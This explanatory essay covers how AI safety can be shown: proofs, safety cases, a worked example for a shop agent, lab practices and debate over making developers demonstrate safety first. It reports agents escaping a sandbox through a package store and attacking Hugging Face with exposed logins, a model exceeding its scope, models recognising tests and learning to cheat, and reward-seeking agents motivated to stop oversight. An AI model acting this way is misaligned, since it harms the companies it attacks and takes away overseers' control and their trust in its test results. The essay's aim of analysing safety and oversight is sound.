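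Supporters can reply that useful guarantees do not require a model of everything. Engineers can prove narrow properties, as well as properties of the software around an AI system. The best example is seL4, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs separate from one another. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, among them a helicopter with people on board. *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques* (Daigle, 2025) quotes Kathleen Fisher, then head of the DARPA office responsible, calling such methods "tried-and-true technology that is ready for widespread adoption". Fisher had led the programme and has since become ARIA's chief executive, so she is not neutral, but the attack tests are good evidence.

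The main barrier has been the effort of writing proofs. This has historically grown steeply with the size of the software, so engineers have verified small cores but few large programs. ARIA is betting that AI can reduce this effort. Dalrymple suggested starting with a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control.

Proof is better suited to some red lines than to others. A rule that an agent may connect only to machines on a written list is precise enough for a short program to enforce, and engineers could prove that the program blocks every other connection. No comparable program could recognise every answer that would help someone poison another person.

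Even the proof about connections would need a good model of the network. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package store, so a proof that they could connect directly only to the store would have been true but would not have stopped them. Engineers would also have had to prove that the store never passed traffic on to the internet. Working logins left exposed online, like those the agents used against Hugging Face, are a different problem, because the software that accepts them may be doing exactly what its specification requires.

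## Arguing that a system is safe: the safety case

Tests leave out some situations, and a proof covers only what its world model includes, so a developer who wants to show that an AI system is safe has to combine several kinds of incomplete evidence. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power do this in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so the developer does not have to show that nothing can go wrong.

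### The parts of a safety case

A safety case for a water tank that an AI system controls might contain:

- a top claim, such as that the tank will overflow less than once in 10,000 years of use
- sub-claims that together support it: the shut-off rule keeps the water below the rim, the software follows the rule, and the sensor and valves rarely fail
- evidence for each sub-claim, such as a machine-checked proof, test results and repair records
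- assumptions, such as that nobody fills the tank with a hose
- doubts that would defeat a step, such as the possibility that the repair records come from a different type of sensor.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts this to AI in six steps. The developer first describes the whole system and its setting, including the people and ordinary software around the models. It then lists concrete unacceptable outcomes, such as a model's weights leaving the company's servers. Next, it justifies its assumptions about the setting, divides the system into smaller parts, and estimates the risk from each part alone. Finally, it looks for harm that the parts could cause only together. This last step matters because agents that are meant to work alone may act together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

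Small doubts about individual steps add up. If a top claim depends on ten sub-claims, and each has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as

10 × 1% = 10%

A false sub-claim does not always lead to harm. But Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable limit on the chance of a catastrophe while a system is in use. To show that a system meets such a limit, a developer needs much firmer sub-claims, or safeguards that still work when a sub-claim is wrong.

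### Unable, contained or trustworthy

Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant, is in jail, or does not steal. A developer can likewise argue that a system is unable to do harm, that restrictions contain it, or that it is trustworthy.

To show that a system is unable to cause a particular harm, experts list the ways it might do so and design safe substitute tasks that any system able to cause the harm in those ways could also do. They then train the system on human demonstrations of these tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out. If it still fails by a wide margin, the developer has strong evidence that it cannot cause the harm, whatever its intentions. Clymer and colleagues give this kind of argument their top rating for strength and their bottom rating for how well it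 will apply to more capable systems. They expect that a system able to do half of all intellectual work, measured by economic value, would have some dangerous abilities.

Developers can no longer argue that AI systems are incapable of some harms. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that evaluations strongly suggested AI systems could not escape to an unmonitored server. A little over two years later, OpenAI's agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

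In an argument from containment, the developer accepts that the system could do harm if it were unrestricted, but claims that it cannot get past the restrictions around it. This is a narrower claim about inability than saying the system cannot do harm at all, but it also becomes weaker as the system becomes more capable. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

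A developer that can rule out neither a system's ability to cause harm nor its opportunity to do so has to argue that the system will not cause harm. Tests provide limited evidence for this because they can miss rare inputs and differ from the conditions of use. The developer also has to rule out that the system is behaving well only until it has a good opportunity to do otherwise. Clymer and colleagues rate the general argument for ruling this out as moderate at best, because nobody can be sure of having thought of every way the argument might fail. They also consider relying on the judgement of AI advisers, but someone would first have to show that the advisers are trustworthy.

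The safety case therefore depends more on the weakest evidence as systems improve. The same happens when a model moves from the laboratory to its users. OpenAI says that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends on containment and monitoring during training. Once customers give a model access to their files and accounts, much of the containment has to be removed, and OpenAI says that alignment and controls on the wider system become increasingly important.

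### A short case for one agent

A developer might use a safety case to argue that an agent will not act outside its authorised scope in a particular deployment. For example, a company might want an agent to fix faults in the software behind its online shop. The agent may change one collection of code and run tests on a copy of the shop. It must not touch the live shop or customers' records, and it must ask a named engineer before doing anything else. The company expects 100,000 runs in three months, and the developer claims that the agent will exceed its scope in no more than 1 in 10,000 runs.

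Inability is no help here, because an agent that can repair the shop's software could also damage the live shop if it found a password. The developer needs the other two kinds of argument:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written scope is clear | Several reviewers classify sample actions in the same way | The samples include the hard cases | An action that the scope does not cover |
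| The agent can rarely reach anything outside its scope | Access settings, a proof about the network filter, experts' attempts to break out | The services that the agent uses have no unknown flaws | A flaw like the one in OpenAI's package store |
| When it can reach further, the agent rarely tries | Test runs and early use by staff | The agent behaves the same way in tests and in use | Recognition of tests, or kinds of task that the tests left out |
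| Monitoring stops most attempts in time | Staged violations mixed into ordinary runs | Real violations resemble the staged ones, and staff respond | A new kind of violation, or an alert that staff dismiss |
| Conditions stay the same | A record of changes to the model, its tools and its instructions | Every change leads to a fresh review | An update that nobody reviewed |

Suppose that the agent can reach something forbidden in 5% of runs, that it tries to in 2% of those, and that monitoring misses 10% of attempts. The share of runs in which it exceeds its scope is then

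0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or exactly 1 in 10,000. But the 2% has to describe the runs in which a way out exists, and those may be unusual. If a way out mostly turns up because an agent is stuck and has gone looking for one, the agent might use it half of the time. The result would then be 1 in 400, or 250 violations in the three months instead of ten.

A developer could support the first and last sub-claims today with careful work. It could partly support the second by removing passwords and closing connections, but OpenAI's agents found new flaws within two days of the company blocking the old ones.

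The third sub-claim is the first that current evidence cannot support. By the rule of three, about 150 runs without an attempt would be enough to put the rate of attempts below 2%, but the developer would also have to know that those runs resembled the awkward moments of real work and that the agent did not recognise them as tests. The developer could not rely on an earlier model's record either, because a new version can be worse at staying within its scope, as GPT-6.1 Astra was. The evidence for the fourth sub-claim has a similar gap, because staged violations only measure how well monitoring catches the kinds of violation that someone thought to stage.

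An honest developer would probably have to claim less. It could keep the live shop's passwords and the customer records on machines the agent has no route to, and claim only that the agent cannot reach them. This claim leaves out much of what a customer means by staying within scope, but the evidence for it would be far better.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do, and who checks

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of ability.

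The documents should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's article for the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn, describes the checks in detail. A colleague outside the group that wrote the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with a separate risk estimate, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. Auditors should get enough access to verify the case, and the company should have a plan for pausing every affected run if the case is undermined, for example by a newly found security flaw.

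The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to use by staff or customers. Starting with training makes sense after July, when most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. But a safety case about a sealed training environment cannot support a claim about an agent working in a customer's systems. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. An internal advisory group may review its decisions to move a model to the next stage of use, and a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board may oversee them.

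In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz calls the September proposal far better than existing practice but doubts that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about arguments that list dangers and deal with them one at a time. He also wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would matter for the shop agent, because blocked attempts are the best evidence about the third sub-claim.

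People outside OpenAI have begun to check some of this. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward subverting the developer's intentions, that hard tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These are close to the sub-claims of a case for trustworthiness.

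Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not cut material merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Findings that rest on conversations with staff need OpenAI's formal confirmation unless Apollo can establish them independently. Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices, but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

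Anthropic had already committed to something similar. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes its policy of making an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. In a pilot report on sabotage, published in October 2025, Anthropic judged the risk from its Claude Opus 4 model to be very low but not completely negligible. It argued that the model was unlikely to have consistent dangerous goals, and that it could not have got far in pursuing them. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall judgement. Such a conclusion applies only to one model as it is actually used. The argument about goals is harder to support for later models, because they may recognise tests without researchers noticing.

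### The Nimrod safety case

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go into service, so they may look mainly for evidence that it is safe. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and that reviewers may not notice what is missing.

Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems drew up a safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft whose design it was responsible for. The safety case should have revealed a fire hazard but did not. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. In the Nimrod Review (2009), an independent inquiry for the British government, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a hot pipe. The hazard came from the aircraft's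 design and from changes that engineers had made to it decades earlier.

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been flying for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left many of the hazards it had listed unresolved, and the Ministry of Defence accepted the work. QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, supported the work without checking it properly.

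The long record was also weaker evidence of safety than it looked, because engineers had added refuelling in the air during the 1980s and the earlier flights had not tested that danger. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it counts years of safe use of earlier models as evidence that a new model with more tools is safe.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has described similar pressures there. He resigned and argued in October 2026 that the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He blames the culture more than a lack of rules, while OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, requiring another document will not help much by itself.

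### Independent challenge and declared assumptions

Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that people would focus on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues would use both. A competent outside group would write the case that the system is dangerous, the developer would write the case that it is safe, and the evaluators would hear several rounds of argument before deciding, much as in a trial. Regulators could pay for the risk case so that it gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case. Auditors would keep checking after approval, and the regulator would withdraw approval if new evidence undermined the safety case.

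OpenAI's written dissent is a modest version of this, but its author works for the company. In October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, who had warned that firing them could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* (Financial Express) reports the company's reply that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising concerns. Whoever is right, an outside challenger would not risk losing a job at the company. But independence was not enough in the Nimrod case, where the adviser was also independent, so a challenger also needs the time, the access and a reason to look hard.

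Another remedy is for developers to publish a list of their assumptions, as Barnett and Thiergart want. If the Nimrod's engineers had been required to write "we assume the aircraft is safe because it has flown for 30 years", someone might have asked which of those years included refuelling in the air. For AI, the list should also cover forecasts about models that do not exist yet. For example, a developer that plans to stop when it sees early signs of a dangerous ability assumes that the signs will appear before the ability does, that its tests will detect them, and that the gap between the two during training will be long enough for it to act. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can currently predict how large that gap is, or whether there is one.

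A declared assumption can still be false, and developers may have to keep some of the list from the public to avoid giving attackers ideas. Barnett and Thiergart would therefore let regulators halt development if outside reviewers find the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. They think nobody can yet justify several of these assumptions for systems that act on their own, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to reject any safety case that relies on such tests to show that a highly capable agent is safe.

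## The argument for making developers demonstrate safety first

If nobody can yet show that a highly capable agent is safe, a government has to decide whether developers may release it in the meantime. If the burden of proof is on the authority, a developer may release a system until someone shows that it is dangerous, whereas if the burden is on the developer, the system stays off the market until the developer has shown that it is safe. Both rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is strong, so the choice between them matters most when the evidence is weak, as it is for AI.

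In his 2023 statement to the Senate forum, Russell argued that developers should bear the burden of demonstrating safety. In September 2026, an interviewer asked him about Amodei's call to slow AI development. He said that slowing down only means heading for the cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. He wants "a barrier across the track", which a developer may pass only after showing that its system has the necessary safety properties.

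### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers cannot reliably prevent certain behaviours by their AI systems.
2. Some of those behaviours would do severe or irreversible harm.
3. Later penalties cannot repair that harm.
4. Developers are better placed than anyone else to produce evidence of safety.
5. So developers should have to demonstrate, before release, that their systems will not behave in those ways.

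The first premise has the most evidence behind it, and some people in the industry accept it. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent preference training and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks none of the available fixes can yet be counted on to work (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). When developers penalise models for cheating, for example, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

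The second premise is more speculative. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* recounts a conversation in which Russell gave two examples of a disaster: a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid or freezes a country's financial system for weeks, and an engineered pathogen. No AI system has caused anything on that scale. The attack on Hugging Face makes the first example easier to believe, but breaking into one company is still far from disabling a power grid. The argument requires only that the chance of disaster be too large to ignore, and people disagree about how large it is.

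Penalties cannot undo deaths, but authorities can sometimes act before harm occurs. Gilman reports that in 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, then lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. The suspension was possible because Anthropic hosts the model. Such an order would not undo an attack that had already happened or disable a copy that someone had already downloaded.

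*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) accepts the fourth premise. It assumes that developers are best placed to improve safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and information, but also that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Together these assumptions support having the developer produce the evidence and somebody else judge it.

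The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that waiting for the demonstration costs less than going ahead without it. Let p be the chance that releasing the system now leads to a disaster which a demonstration would have prevented, H the cost of the disaster, and D the cost of the delay. Waiting is worthwhile on average if

p × H > D

Russell put the cost of the COVID pandemic at $16 trillion in his conversation with Gilman. If an AI disaster would cost as much, and a delay would cost $50 billion, waiting pays whenever p is above

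50 billion / 16 trillion ≈ 0.3%

For a failure that would cost $1 million, the same delay would not be worth its cost even if the failure were certain. The argument for requiring a demonstration of safety is therefore much stronger for a few catastrophic behaviours than for everything a chatbot might get wrong.

Averages also leave out whether people consent to the risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can refuse, but people exposed to the risks of AI need a government to refuse for them. Supporters of fast development could answer that AI offers much larger benefits, including cures for people who will otherwise die, and that those people have not consented to a delay either.

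### What Russell wants developers to show

In his Senate statement, Russell asks, at a minimum, for proof that a system will not cross certain red lines. If a system crossed one anyway, the authorities would immediately shut it down and remove it from the market, and might fine the provider.

He has since added numbers. At a conference in Munich he said that the developer should show before deployment that the risk of losing control is below a strictly defined threshold. According to The New World's *Germansplaining*, he compared this with the one-in-a-million annual risk of a nuclear meltdown that society accepts. For human extinction, he suggested that people might accept one in 100 million, roughly the risk from an asteroid. Some chief executives acknowledge a risk closer to one in ten, so the industry is off by a factor of

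(1/10) / (1/100,000,000) = 10 million

The one-in-ten figure is still a guess. According to Mint, the nuclear limit Russell gave in New Delhi was ten times stricter than the one he used in Munich. His numbers are better read as illustrations of how strict a limit might be than as proposals for a law.

Even the strict limit requires a choice about how much loss to accept. If one in 100 million is an annual risk, it amounts to an average of only 80 deaths a year in a population of 8 billion, although an average is an odd way to describe an event that kills everybody or nobody. At an event in New Delhi, Russell asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence (NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*). They could then be far more lenient about defamation than about pathogens.

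### Medicines, aircraft and reactors

Russell says that governments already regulate medicines, aviation and nuclear power in this way. In all three industries the maker has to satisfy a regulator before the public is exposed to the product, but what the maker has to show differs a great deal:

| Product | What the maker must show | Limit on failure | Where AI differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | In clinical trials, that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use | No single number | A general-purpose model has no stated use |
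| Aircraft | By analysing the design and testing it, that a catastrophic failure is extremely unlikely | About one in a billion flight hours | Nobody designed the model's weights or knows how they can fail |
| Nuclear reactor | By analysing the plant, that the risk of a severe accident is below a limit | Between one in a million and one in 10 million a year, in Russell's figures | A model may behave differently when it recognises a test |

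Medicines are the most popular comparison, but the evidence required for them is weaker than many people assume. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none suffers a particular side effect, the rule of three implies that its rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If 10 million people then take the drug, as many as 10,000 could still suffer it. Regulators can accept this risk because the drug also helps people, doctors can report reactions and stop prescribing it, and one patient's reaction does not spread to the next. If an AI system helped someone release a pathogen, withdrawing the system would not stop the pathogen from spreading.

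In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published *Safe before sale*, a paper on what regulators of foundation models could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Foundation models are general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, later gathered experts on the FDA, medicine and AI to discuss the same question. Its *FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that the FDA's approach suits finished applications best, where someone can test whether a product works for its purpose. A regulator of the underlying model would have to identify every possible harm in advance, which may be impossible. The group suggests that financial regulators' approach to system-wide risks may be more useful for these models.

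The same experts found much in the FDA's approach that AI regulators could copy. Approval before sale is potentially a regulator's most powerful tool, because a company cannot earn anything from its product until it complies. Once a drug is on the market, the FDA has significantly less power to act. The FDA has also made companies produce new information, which helped create a field of expertise about how drugs work. It requires evidence of benefit as well as safety, which AI companies seldom have to provide.

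Aviation and nuclear power are closer to the standard Russell wants, but they depend on knowledge that AI developers lack. Engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown from the reactor's design and the separately measured failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, rather than by running a million reactors for a year. A neural network has no parts whose failure rates can be measured this way. Applied unchanged, a limit of one in a billion would keep neural networks out of any role where their failure could bring down an aircraft.

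### A bar too high or too low

The main difficulty with this argument is deciding how strict the standard should be. A standard that no developer can meet is effectively a ban, but regulators would learn little about which systems are dangerous from one that every developer can meet.

With current tests, a safety requirement can easily be too strict for developers to show they meet it, or too loose to exclude dangerous systems. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in 100 million requires 300 million runs without a failure. Showing that it is below 1% requires only 300, but a dangerous agent that recognises tests would pass as easily as a harmless one. Wording the requirement more loosely does not help. According to Schuett and colleagues, general principles such as "systems should be safe and secure" give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce, while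 detailed rules soon go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

A calculation shows why moving the bar is not enough. Suppose that developers submit 1,000 systems, of which 200 are dangerous, and compare three ways of deciding which ones to approve:

| Demonstration | Safe systems that pass | Dangerous systems that pass | Share of approved systems that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, with weak evidence | 792 of 800 | 190 of 200 | 19% |
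| Strict, with weak evidence | 16 of 800 | 2 of 200 | 11% |
| Moderate, with better evidence | 560 of 800 | 10 of 200 | 2% |

The strict version rejects nearly every system, yet one in nine of those it approves is dangerous. The third version approves far more systems with far fewer mistakes, because its evidence better separates safe systems from dangerous ones. If the evidence is poor, a regulator can only choose between approving more dangerous systems and rejecting more safe ones.

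Russell replies that the rule would itself improve the evidence. He told the Senate forum that an important side effect would be that developers do more research on predictable and controllable systems. At present a company can sell a system it does not understand, so it has limited reason to spend money on understanding it. If approval depended on that understanding, the product's whole value would too.

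Such an incentive has some room to work. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and colleagues (2024) estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. They called on large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. AISI's finding that differences in resistance to attack mainly reflect companies' effort also suggests that more effort brings results, at least on problems that companies can measure.

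But a strong incentive does not guarantee a solution, and Bengio, Hinton and colleagues admit that they do not know whether technical work can solve the basic problems in time. A company that needs a certificate will also look for the cheapest way to get one, which may be to train its models to do well on the regulator's tests rather than to make them safer. A regulator could reduce this problem, but not remove it, by keeping some tests secret and changing them often.

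A second reply is that a standard could block the most capable systems without blocking the rest. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues point out that safety is easier to demonstrate when a system's abilities are limited. A model that cannot write working attack code, for example, can meet a rule against breaking into computer systems without any advance in understanding how models work. For the most capable agents, the rule would act as a ban until better evidence existed, and Russell would say that a barrier is meant to do this. Critics can fairly ask him to call it a ban, so that the public knows what it is being asked to give up.

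A developer can also meet a strict standard by claiming less and getting approval only for restricted use, as with the online shop's agent. Schuett and colleagues suggest how regulators could begin before anyone knows the right rules. They would first set broad principles and closely supervise how developers follow them, then write more specific rules as they learn. This is probably the most workable approach, but it relies heavily on the judgement of officials who, according to the same paper, start with limited expertise.

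### Agents that no test can clear

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024) that the dilemma has no solution for long-term planning agents. These systems pursue a goal over a long period and plan far more effectively than people do.

The main example in this argument is an agent trained to get as much reward as possible. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from CHAI, the research centre that Russell founded, describes a dilemma in testing such an agent. People can withhold the reward, so an agent that plans well enough has a reason to stop them if it ever can. If a test gives it no real opportunity to do so, the agent does best by behaving well, and its good behaviour doesn't show whether it would take a real one. If the opportunity is real, the test itself may cause the loss of control that it was meant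 to rule out.

In the table above, this means that dangerous agents pass at the same rate as safe ones. A fifth of the approved agents would still be dangerous, the same share as before testing, however strict the test. Cohen and colleagues would therefore forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, rather than ask them to demonstrate safety, and would tightly control the resources needed to build them.

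Today's agents do not fully fit the description. OpenAI's agents wrote out their plans to break into Hugging Face, and AISI's tests found others attacking outsiders, so testing still finds dangerous tendencies. The argument is about more capable successors and assumes that training produces agents that maximise reward over the long term. Christiano says in his lectures that current methods produce models that aim for high scores, but a model can aim for a high score on one task without planning for years to protect a supply of reward.

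Under the proposal, regulators would also need to recognise "sufficiently capable" agents before anyone builds them. Regulators often use the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to how an agent behaves. *Position* (2025), which cites Cohen and colleagues, instead proposes regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. These sequences are more directly related to the danger but harder to measure in advance.

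Russell wants developers of most AI systems to demonstrate safety before release. He goes further for systems that people could lose control of, telling NDTV that countries need cast-iron guarantees that such systems cannot be built, "let alone deployed".

### The cost of waiting

Opponents of requiring approval before release argue that delay would harm people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a polemical essay from 2026, gives the example of beta blockers, now a common treatment for high blood pressure. The FDA first approved one in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials are blamed when a drug harms people but seldom when one arrives late, so they are too cautious. Delaying an AI model could hold back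 medical research, cyber security and much of the economy at once.

This is a serious objection, and the condition p × H > D already includes it. But some of the essay's figures make approval look slower than it is. It contrasts the 10–15 months an AI model lasts with the 10–15 years a drug takes. The drug figure runs from discovery to registration, so it includes finding and testing the drug as well as waiting for approval. Customers could also keep using earlier models during a review, whereas a patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment. Those customers would lose only the new model's advantage over the old one while they waited.

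The essay adds that requiring approval for AI systems might violate the US constitutional protection of free speech, because these systems produce speech. This objection applies more naturally to a rule about what a chatbot may write than to one about which computers an agent may access.

### Safety as a property of use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object that a model by itself is neither safe nor unsafe. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to a customer or to the victim of a fraud. They would rather invest in resilience, meaning stronger defences that limit harm wherever an attack comes from, such as filters that catch fraudulent email. Those defences work against every model, including stolen and foreign ones, and nobody has to predict which model will be dangerous.

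Some supporters of regulation share the first half of this view. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* says that tests of a model like GPT-4 reveal very little about the overall safety of an app built on it. But in the earlier *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), the institute asked the EU to put the burden of proof on developers of foundation models before wide distribution. The two positions are compatible because a developer can demonstrate that a system is safe in a particular setting, as a safety case does, and the company that builds the app can then do the same for its own product.

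The objection also applies better to misuse than to misbehaviour that nobody asked for. No user told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and better email filters would not have changed what they were trying to do. Resilience would still have helped, because Hugging Face could have fixed the flaws that the agents used. Resilience against biological weapons takes much longer, because a country needs years to build up vaccines and protective equipment. Resilience and approval before release are therefore both worth having, though a government with little money may have to choose between them.

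### Learning by releasing gradually

If developers had to demonstrate safety entirely in advance, they would lose what they learn from releasing a model in stages, as OpenAI did with its model for long tasks. On this view, the regulator should supervise the stages instead of making a single decision before release.

Under the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal for the EU, developers would have to prove a model is safe before distributing it on a large scale, but could first release it in stages through a controlled service, without giving users a copy. The early stages would then provide some of the evidence of safety. If a failure could kill many people, however, developers need to demonstrate safety before even the first stage.

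### Liability and insurance

Another alternative is to let companies release what they like and make them pay for any damage. A company knows more about its system than any official does, and the prospect of large claims gives it a reason to use that knowledge to prevent harm. Nobody has to define "safe" in advance. If insurance is compulsory, insurers will charge reckless developers more.

Liability works well for moderate harm but deters too little when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) put Anthropic's initial value at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A disaster as costly as COVID would cost more than ten times that. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes. Claimants also have to prove which system caused the harm and who was responsible, which AI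 Now's experts describe as significant barriers.

Insurers would need to know the probability of a disaster, and no one has a reliable estimate of it. A fair premium for covering a $16 trillion disaster is $16 billion a year if the annual chance is 1 in 1,000, but $160 million if it is 1 in 100,000. An insurer that cannot tell which probability is right cannot set a sensible price, and no insurer could pay a $16 trillion claim.

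Liability can still support a requirement to demonstrate safety. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues would hold developers liable if their safety claims turn out to be false, which would discourage them from exaggerating. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the US Congress, has proposed combining the approaches through certification that a system can be contained, liability for agents on the open internet, mandatory insurance, and criminal penalties for releasing an uncertified model (Khanna, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks report new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control, so courts may begin to settle who is liable before legislators do.

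### Competition from abroad

The most politically powerful objection is that a country that makes its developers wait will fall behind one that does not. In May 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he did not want anything to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. The order would have required little. According to Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026), companies could volunteer to give the government access to new models for 90 days before launch, and a clause ruled out reading the order as permission for mandatory licensing. Two months later, the White House's departing AI adviser said there would be no formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

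A less careful rival could take the lead, and its systems might then cause the disaster. Russell answers that losing control of a system would endanger every country, including the one that built it, so all have an interest in minimum standards. He points to the agreement to ban CFCs, the refrigerant gases that were destroying the ozone layer.

The comparison with refrigerants supports Russell's case less than he suggests. Manufacturers had other refrigerants to turn to, and no country expected to gain a military advantage from keeping the old ones. Governments that want the most capable AI for their armed forces are more tempted to cheat. Russell's point is more convincing within one country. He believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to disarm but that investors would fire any who did so alone (The Straits Times' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing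 expert*). A rule that binds all of them would remove the fear of being fired for acting alone.

### Rules that suit the largest companies

A costly safety demonstration favours large developers, which can hire lawyers and survive a delayed launch when small companies and university laboratories may be unable to. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning bending regulation to serve the companies it covers (Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026)).

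Limiting the duty to the few most capable systems would partly answer this concern. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research, and companies that can pay for the largest training runs can also afford a safety case. But the threshold has to rise as computing becomes cheaper, or it will soon cover the small developers it was meant to protect.

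Capture can also happen inside the regulator. The companies the FDA regulates pay fees for its reviews, and AI Now's experts warn that answering to them for its budget weakens the agency. Expertise is an even harder problem in AI. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. A regulator would have to recruit from the companies it supervises. The fourth premise, that developers know most about their own systems, is therefore also a reason to distrust a demonstration they control. Public money for reviewers would help, and so would mandatory outside audits, which former AI advisers to Trump and Biden jointly proposed in May 2026.

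### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model would have to show that the model stays safe after strangers have altered it. This is much harder than showing that a hosted service is safe, and for the most capable models the requirement would probably amount to a ban on publishing the weights. Researchers would lose a way to study those models independently, and small companies would depend more on a few suppliers.

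Russell accepts the consequence. In 2023 he wanted every copy of an open model to register itself and to contain code that a regulator could use to shut it down. But people who can remove an open model's safety training could presumably remove the shutdown code too. He has since told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that nobody can stop software from spreading, so manufacturers must build a permanent lock into the chips instead. He thinks open-weight models may be so capable within a year that publishing them is like handing weapons to billions of people.

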